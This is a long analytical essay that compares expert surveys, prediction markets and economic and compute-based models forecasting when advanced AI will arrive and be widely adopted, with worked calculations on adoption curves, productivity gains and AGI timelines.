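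*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, explains who counts as a superforecaster. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site both dealt with geopolitics, so their records are only indirect evidence that they can forecast a technology fifteen years ahead.

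### Forecasts of use

The median expert on the LEAP panel expected generative AI to assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page from the prediction market Manifold. The share was about 4% in late 2024. Members of the public expected 10% in 2030, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on surveys about AI.

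So far, use has grown faster than the experts expected. The measured share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, already more than halfway from their forecast for 2025 to their forecast for 2027. The share has grown by roughly 30% a year since late 2024. If that growth rate holds, it will reach 18% during 2030. If the share instead keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will be only 12% or 13% by the end of 2030.

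For the share to reach the forecast 18%, users would also have to rely on AI for more of their work, since it would reach only about 16% if every worker used AI as much as current users do. Traders on the Manifold page expected a slightly higher share than the experts, with a median between 20% and 25%, but very few people had traded, and they used play money.

LEAP has fewer forecasts of use for 2040. One is about companionship, defined broadly to include emotional support and social interaction. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI for this at least once a day by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% at the time of the survey. Chatbots like today's could fulfil that forecast, so it is not evidence that the panel expects advanced AI by 2040.

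Experts and superforecasters differed more about driverless cars, a use of AI that needs physical equipment. Experts expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while superforecasters expected 8%. The share in late 2024 was 0.27%.

### AI's overall effect by 2040

LEAP also asked how important AI will be in 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change comparable to the rise of humans.

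The survey ran in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In the second round, experts on average gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Together, these add up to a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in the first round. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times.

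| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Superforecasters shifted their forecasts more than experts did, and the level they most often rated most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century."

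These levels measure importance rather than adoption. For example, most American adults have a credit card, yet credit cards rank below electricity. The result is good evidence that experts expect AI to matter a great deal by 2040, but weak evidence about how many people will use it.

### AGI by 2050, with conditions

LEAP's headline date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The spring survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. A system can qualify even if running it costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability of that agreement separately, before giving a date.

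The median expert put the probability at 80%. On the assumption that it happens, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Including the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century gives:

chance by 2039 ≈ 0.80 × 25% = 20%

chance by 2050 ≈ 0.80 × 50% = 40%

This is approximate, because it multiplies medians from separate questions, but it suggests that the experts would put the odds at even only by the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

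The chance of advanced AI by 2040 should be higher than 20%. A system that could do most computer work but failed in a handful of occupations would count as advanced AI but not as LEAP's AGI. But an employer would rarely replace a worker with a system that cost five times as much, so LEAP's AGI could exist for some time before many firms wanted it. The institute's footnote adds some confusion by describing AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance but covers fewer tasks.

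Another answer in the same survey suggests that the experts may have been too cautious. They gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters said 2028. During the survey, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings away from that, and AI would get there by early 2027 even at METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months. If GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week with 50% success, as The Information reported, the length of task it can complete with 80% success is probably between four and ten hours, so it may already have reached the milestone. The experts could still be right about AGI, which covers much more than software, but they seem to have made that forecast expecting the software trend to slow sharply.

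Forecasts that use easier definitions give much earlier dates. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter forecasts, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI". About 1,900 people had answered the first question and 1,800 the second. The general system has to pass tests that include a two-hour Turing test and using a robot to assemble a model car, while the weak version doesn't need a robot. Neither has to outperform professionals at their jobs.

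In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22% said that AGI already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. A wide range of tasks is much less than every occupation, and some readers could think today's models qualify. Just over half of the researchers also said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both that it needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will arrive within five years.

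### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

AI Impacts has asked researchers the same two questions since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how their expectations have changed. The first is when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The second is the same question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which researchers in each survey put the chance of each at 50%. The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

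| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which experts expect AI to be able to do every task is 19 years earlier than it was in the 2016 survey, and nearly all of that change has come since 2022. AI Impacts collected the most recent answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so they don't reflect almost two years of unusually fast progress. A survey today would probably give an earlier date. Both questions also include physical work, such as surgery and laying cables, which AI doesn't have to be able to do to count as advanced.

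The gap between the two columns looks absurd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so no researcher had to give contradictory answers to produce it. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. With groups that large, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 69 years, so something about the questions must have caused it.

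Grace and colleagues point out two differences between the questions that may have contributed to the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about jobs that are hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who has been thinking about "tasks".

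Some people may have thought about adoption although they were told to consider only feasibility. Nobody can tell how many did, so the 69 years are not an estimate of the adoption lag.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the first group put even odds 17 years away and the second group put them 34 years away, which is 2040 and 2057 counting from 2023. Whether researchers appear to support a forecast for 2040 therefore depends on which version of the question they were asked.

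The change in forecasts over time is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. Even so, the change between 2022 and 2023 is puzzling, because the expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years closer, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average. Many of those tasks were already expected soon, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds more about AI in general than about particular tasks.

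### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

In its first survey, LEAP described three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute originally reported, incorrectly, as a 23% chance of that scenario happening.

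The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is:

expected share = 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

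A panelist who believes the chance of rapid progress is 23% could correctly answer 36%. Another might think rapid progress is much more likely but expect the panel to be slow to admit it, and also answer 36%. Many people probably didn't do this calculation. The scenarios ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question.

The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so the institute could not score a direct question but can count votes. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which seems fair, since the forecasts of work hours and driverless cars don't depend on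 it. But many readers most wanted to know how likely rapid progress is, and titotal reasonably suggests asking for that probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored.

A commenter on the same post objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. It includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032. The institute's researchers replied that "best match" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario. That is true, but people who read three ambitious scenarios may treat the least ambitious one as the minimum.

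LEAP's question about AGI also depends on a future vote, although it does ask for a probability. A panelist who expects colleagues to take five years to recognise AGI should give a date five years after he expects it to arrive.

### Agreement on capability, disagreement on effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public how likely they thought each scenario was. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.

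Their economic forecasts were much less dramatic. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% in the medium term and 1.7% in the long term. Economists mentioned delays in adopting AI, an ageing population and possible shortages of infrastructure as reasons not to expect faster growth.

Even in the rapid scenario, in which machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of only 3.5%. They expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, twenty years later, with AI causing about half of the fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. They may have expected most adults to stay in the labour force because firms adopt AI slowly, or because people would still have plenty to do that others will pay for. Some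 respondents may also have found the scenario hard to take seriously and stayed close to the figures they knew.

By asking about each scenario separately, Karger and colleagues could work out what people disagreed about. A consistent forecaster's overall growth forecast should be an average across the scenarios:

growth = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃

Here each p is the probability of one scenario, and g is the growth expected in it. Suppose one forecaster gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios chances of 40%, 40% and 20%, and expects growth of 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in them. The weighted average is 2.5%. A second forecaster expects the same growth in each scenario but thinks rapid progress twice as likely and slow progress half as likely, and gets 2.8%. A third agrees with the first on everything except growth in the rapid scenario, which they expect to be 8%, and gets 3.4%.

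These numbers are invented, but in the survey too, experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of capability would therefore settle only the smaller part of their disagreement.

### What a median hides

In both surveys, forecasts differed more within professions than between them. LEAP's researchers made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists expected much the same as people in the AI industry. But when LEAP asked in 2025 whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of experts gave a chance of at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less, as Sarma and colleagues also note. The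 median was 60%. The top quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected at most 10%.

AI Impacts instead fits a probability curve to each researcher's three answers, averages the curves, and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. This keeps each person's uncertainty, but the resulting date can still mislead. If 51 of 100 researchers were certain that machines would do every task by 2035, and the other 49 were certain that it would take until 2100, the average would pass 50% in 2035. If only two of the 51 switched to 2100, the average wouldn't pass 50% until 2100. Real answers are more spread out, so the date moves more smoothly, but it can still fall in a year that few respondents would have picked.

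Survey results also depend on who answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists, because optimism about the field is one reason to join it. AI Impacts may have the opposite problem. It invites people who have published at six academic venues, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. Only 10% of the 19,874 invitations in 2024 led to a response. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could identify responded to the earlier surveys at similar rates, but people with strong views may still have been more likely to reply. LEAP chose its experts by hand, and only 20 of the 339 worked at one of five leading AI companies. Readers who think those staff know best should expect LEAP's dates to be too late, but having so few of them may be an advantage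 if their employers' enthusiasm has biased them.

Elon University in North Carolina asked technology experts to describe in their own words how AI might change life by 2040, and published the answers in 2024. Many of the experts wrote about privacy and inequality. The answers can suggest possibilities that a questionnaire would leave out, but they can't be averaged into a probability, and the experts were not a random sample.

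Hardly any of these surveys cover both when AI will reach a given capability and how long adoption will then take. Scott Alexander estimates both in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that it would then take less than three years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. He bases this on the personal computer, which he thinks took about twenty years to go from invaluable to present in most jobs, and halves that time because AI has spread faster so far.

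His two median estimates add up to 2044, though this is only a rough way to combine them because either period could turn out much shorter or longer. If the lag doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and straight lines join the dates he gives, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2040 is roughly 30%. These are one writer's guesses, but they show that the chance depends heavily on the lag. If the lag were certain to be three years, the same dates for AGI would put the chance at about 57%.

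## Forecasts calculated from models

Scott Alexander's estimate was a small model that combined a guess for the date of AGI with a guess for the adoption lag. Larger models replace some of the guesses with measurements, but small changes to the remaining guesses can still move the result by years.

### An S-curve through two points

The simplest forecast of adoption extends a survey result along an S-curve. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US firms that use AI in any business function rose from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026. Rearranging the logistic function turns the curve into a straight line:

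ln(share / (K − share)) = r(t − t0)

The fraction divides the firms that have adopted by those that eventually will but haven't yet. Its logarithm rises by r every year. With a ceiling K of 100%, the two points give:

November 2025: ln(17/83) = −1.586

October 2026: ln(24/76) = −1.153

The logarithm rose by 0.433 in eleven months, so r is about 0.47 a year. The logarithm is zero when half of firms have adopted AI, and at that rate it takes 2.4 years to rise from −1.153 to zero. Half of firms would therefore use AI by early 2029. At 90% adoption the logarithm is 2.197, which the curve reaches in late 2033.

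The dates depend on the inputs, so the table also shows dates calculated with a starting share of 18%, which is Allen's figure for the end of 2025, and a ceiling of 60%, because some firms may never need AI.

| Share in November 2025 | Ceiling | r | 50% of firms | 80% of firms | 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100% | 0.47 | early 2029 | early 2032 | late 2033 |
| 18% | 100% | 0.40 | late 2029 | early 2033 | early 2035 |
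| 17% | 60% | 0.57 | spring 2030 | never | never |
| 18% | 60% | 0.48 | end of 2030 | never | never |

A difference of one percentage point in the first survey result delays the 90% date by more than a year. The ceiling on adoption matters even more, and it can't be estimated from the data so far. Starting from 17%, the curve reaches 33.6% of firms using AI in October 2027 if the ceiling is 100%, and 32.5% if it is 60%. That gap is too small to show which ceiling is right, because a change in the survey's wording moved the result by about seven points in 2025. By October 2028 the gap would be about four points, which might be enough if adoption had followed a smooth curve until then.

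A more basic limitation is that these dates concern any use of AI, however slight. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, comes closer to what a forecast of advanced AI needs because it splits automation into two parts:

share of tasks automated = share AI can do × share of those that firms have automated

The first part, the share of tasks AI can do, grows as AI improves. Only the second, the share of those tasks that firms have handed over, follows an S-curve, with its own ceiling and speed. If AI could do 80% of an office's tasks and the firm had handed over a quarter of those, AI would be doing 20% of the work. The Census figure measures neither part, so even a perfect projection of it would not show when advanced AI will be in general use.

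### Models that compare costs

Many economic models derive adoption from costs. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI as soon as that costs no more than paying a person to do it. The cost of using AI includes the computing power, with any repeated attempts, and the wages of whoever checks and corrects the result:

cost with AI = computing cost + wage × hours of checking

Suppose an employee who earns $40 an hour takes an hour to write a summary. If AI can write it with $6 of computing power and the employee needs 15 minutes to check the result, the total cost is $16, and the firm switches to AI. The firm doesn't switch if checking takes 55 minutes, because the total is then nearly $43. Cheaper computing can't make AI worth using for a task that takes as long to check as to do, so adoption in this model depends heavily on reliability.

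The rule includes no delay for managers to notice the saving or reorganise the work. Esposito and Zhang apply it only to established workflows, where the systems needed to run AI are already in place. They note that a firm that first had to pay for integration would also need future savings large enough to cover it.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, assumed much slower adoption in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which appeared in 2024. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that estimates the gain to the whole economy from savings on individual tasks:

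productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated in Fortune (2024) that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks in the American economy over ten years and cut their costs by about 14% on average. That would raise productivity by about 0.66% over the decade, or 0.06% a year. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, his published paper puts the increase in GDP at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years. MIT Sloan notes that Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% increase in world GDP over a similar period.

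Acemoglu got his 4.6% by multiplying two figures: the 19.9% of tasks that researchers had estimated AI could affect, and the 23% of those that he assumed firms would find worthwhile to automate within ten years. The 23%, which sets the speed of adoption, came from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, although much of the work in question involves language. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) objects that language models can cost much less to run. In its experiment, 300 translators completed nearly 1,400 tasks with AI, and the computing for all the tasks cost less than a dollar.

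That paper therefore dropped the 23%. It also replaced Acemoglu's 27% gain on each task with a 61.2% gain, by assuming that larger models would help workers more. A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), tested consultants, data analysts and managers, extended the trend over ten years, and arrived at 175.1%. Both multiplied by labour's 57% share of costs:

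2024 version: 19.9% × 61.2% × 57% ≈ 6.9%

2025 version: 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 19.9%

The last result is about thirty times Acemoglu's, from nearly the same formula. It is probably too high even on its own assumptions, because it uses the 175.1% increase in output per hour where the theorem uses the time saved, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175.1% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task, and using 64% gives a gain of about 7%.

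Dropping the 23% also requires the strong assumption that firms will use AI for every suitable task within ten years. Cheap computing doesn't guarantee that, as the example of the summary shows. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is a financial bubble, warns that "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". Acemoglu's 23% may be too low for language models, but the right figure is unlikely to be 100%.

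Even if Acemoglu's ten-year forecast is right, it ends in about 2034, and a forecast for 2040 has to cover the years after that. He left out gains from better science because they might take longer than ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), replies that Acemoglu's paper would be misleading if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15.

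In 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated that half of the work activities people then did could be automated by some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Its scenarios included assumptions about how fast the technology would develop, when it would become cheaper than workers, and how long it would take to spread, so the range is closer to a date for adoption than most AI forecasts are. However, the range is wide, and it was published only a few months after ChatGPT was released.

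McKinsey's productivity estimates were similarly wide. *Intersections of Web3 and AI* (2024) quotes the firm as expecting generative AI to add 0.1% to 0.6% a year over the next 10 to 20 years. All automation together could add 0.5% to 3.4% a year, assuming workers who lost tasks to machines would be just as productive at other work.

### Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy

Acemoglu based his forecast on AI's abilities roughly as they were in 2024. In *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, those abilities improve as investment grows. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms. (An algorithm that needs half as many operations doubles the effective compute of the same chips.) More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output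 pays for more chips and research.

The link between effective compute and the tasks AI can do is the hardest to measure, because nobody has yet built a system that can do every task. Users of GATE choose how much effective compute full automation requires. Raising that requirement 1,000-fold delays full automation by three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or by about ten years if it doubles each year.

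GATE's treatment of adoption is optimistic. It calculates what would happen if a benevolent planner ran the economy to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how investment will affect AI. Building chips or other capital too quickly adds costs, and energy may limit computing, but these constraints mainly affect production. They don't cover delays such as a hospital waiting for a trial or a manager distrusting the software. The model therefore seems better suited to showing how fast automation could go than how fast ordinary firms would adopt it.

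Epoch AI acknowledges other simplifications. The model has no separate limit on training data, and its list of tasks is fixed, so AI never creates new work for people. It covers only two extremes for workers who lose tasks, in which they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force for good. Users can change many of the settings, which makes GATE useful for testing arguments, but its dates are no more reliable than those settings.

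### From faster coding to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also has a model that estimates when there will be an Automated Coder, the group's term for AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) presents the August version, which makes this estimate in three ways.

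One method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. Its weakness is that nobody knows what length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. Another method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue such a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder, then estimate when revenue will reach that level, allowing for the slower growth they expect.

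The group gives most weight to the remaining method, which uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and d is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

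Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, and it is surprisingly uncertain. The table varies the present uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two guesses.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
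| 1.2 | High end of the same study | spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff may be too enthusiastic. In informal polls in October, they put the productivity gain from their best internal model at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Using that figure, the formula would put the Automated Coder four months away. Infobae reports that METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

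The doubling time is partly a matter of judgement too. Two surveys at Anthropic showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. After correcting for an unusually large jump in the models, the forecasters got about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. If the true figure were ten months, his date would move from 2028 to early 2030.

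Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same person chose the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without realising it, and that Eli Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own figures.

The three forecasters also adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved his dates later because the model might contain mistakes and because training data might run short. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and cut it to 60%. Their final forecasts in August were:

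| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Although they share a model, their 90% dates are forty years apart. All three dates also assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows.

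### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. Its main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the published version, as Infobae also notes. The forecasters calculated that progress in AI was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

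In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast draws on several calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
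| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing contribution per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the old model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, but it is hard to trust. The old model simulates many possible futures, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times. Few remained, and they came from a model that had just failed to predict the present, for reasons the group hasn't settled on. When the forecasters also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

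The other calculations use simpler methods. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and some depend on what its staff say about their own productivity, so a single error in those data could move several of the dates together.

The group's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported this as a delay and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had changed its set of tasks. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but anyone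 who planned around one of these dates would have had to redo the plan within months.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. There may be a slowdown, since Anthropic has already postponed training its next flagship model to improve its safeguards.

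The group could be right about 2027 without advanced AI being in mass use by then, because a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company with no customers. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would more than meet the definition of advanced AI, but this forecast is also about when the AI will exist, not when it will be in mass use.

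Suppose such a system went on sale at the end of 2027 and 1% of firms adopted it immediately. If it spread with an r of 0.47, the rate for any use of AI in the Census projection, half of firms would have it by late 2037. With an r of 0.14, the rate at which electric motors spread through American factories, that would take until about 2060. Neither rate comes from data on advanced AI, because no such data exist.

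### How much comes from data

The S-curve projection depends largely on the data for the next year or two and on the assumed ceiling for the 2030s. Another year of surveys would improve the projection. Acemoglu's figure for savings per task came from experiments, and researchers could also measure his rate of adoption by tracking how many suitable tasks firms hand over to AI.

The AI Futures model uses the most recent data, nearly all of it about coding and AI research. Its forecasts for other white-collar work rest on the further assumption that skill in research will soon produce skill in everything else. GATE covers the whole economy, but its forecasts depend on how much effective compute full automation would take. More surveys wouldn't settle that, though it should become clearer as AI takes over more tasks.

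Sarma and colleagues argue that influential models of AI progress need the kind of outside scrutiny that climate models get, including tests of how much each assumption changes the result. The AI Futures Project deserves some credit for publishing its inputs and reporting its misses, but its forecasters still evaluate their own forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to prepare for scenarios built from forecasts rather than plan around a single date.

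### Scenarios without probabilities

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible versions of 2030 without estimating how likely each one is. It scores each scenario on six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Officials can then test whether a policy would work in all five.

To build the scenarios in 2023, the office started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It ruled out those whose outcomes didn't make sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition rewrote the scenarios and separated job losses from adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers.

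Two of the five scenarios show how much adoption can vary at the same level of capability. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028, and AI automates many digital tasks but still needs people for open-ended ones. Capability scores 1 out of 5 in each. Adoption scores 1 in Slow Burn, where public opposition and legal liability limit how much firms let AI do, and about 3 in Open Frontier, where cheap models are available from many suppliers. Even with an adoption score of 1, many office workers in Slow Burn manage several agents during the day.

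In the other three scenarios, AI can do at least most of what a remote worker does by 2030. The experts picked the five scenarios for their variety, and the office wanted some that would stretch policymakers' thinking, so three out of five does not mean a 60% chance of advanced AI by then. Adding another slow scenario would lower the proportion to half without making advanced AI any less likely.

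The office also looks briefly ahead to 2040. In Slow Burn, firms might gradually learn to use AI well, or its economic effect might stay modest, like that of information technology in the 1990s. Researchers might also find a new method after the slowdown, when institutions are not prepared for it. These outcomes differ so much that the scenario helps little in choosing a date for general use, though it shows what planners would need to watch.

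The five scenarios leave out an important possibility, that AI becomes highly capable but adoption stays as low as in Slow Burn. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies roughly this future if AI advances quickly. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, because people trust reliable systems and find more uses for them, but it acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI became very capable.

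## Whether past progress justifies expecting more

Nearly every forecast of advanced AI extends some past trend. A forecaster can defend this by arguing that a trend that has lasted a long time will probably last longer, or by working out what has caused the trend and asking whether those causes will continue. The first argument requires almost no knowledge of AI, so we can't learn much from it.

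### Arguing from how long a trend has lasted

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, begins by treating every possible daily chance of sunrise, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, and then adjusts for what has happened. If something has happened n times in a row, the chance that it will happen the next m times as well is:

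chance that it continues = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

From the end of 2026 to the end of 2040, m is 14 years. Training compute has grown unusually fast since about 2010, so n is 16 and the chance that it keeps doing so through 2040 is 17/31, or 55%. Scores on capability tests have risen faster only since about 2024, so n is 3 and the chance of that trend lasting is 4/18, or 22%. Researchers have improved AI in one way or another for all 70 years since 1956, and the chance of that continuing is 71/85, or 84%. All three are trends in AI progress, and the rule doesn't specify which one to use.

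People can also apply the rule to a run of failures. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, began by counting each year since the Dartmouth workshop as a failed attempt to build AGI. After 70 such years, the chance of success by 2040 is:

14 / (70 + 14 + 1) = 14/85 ≈ 16%

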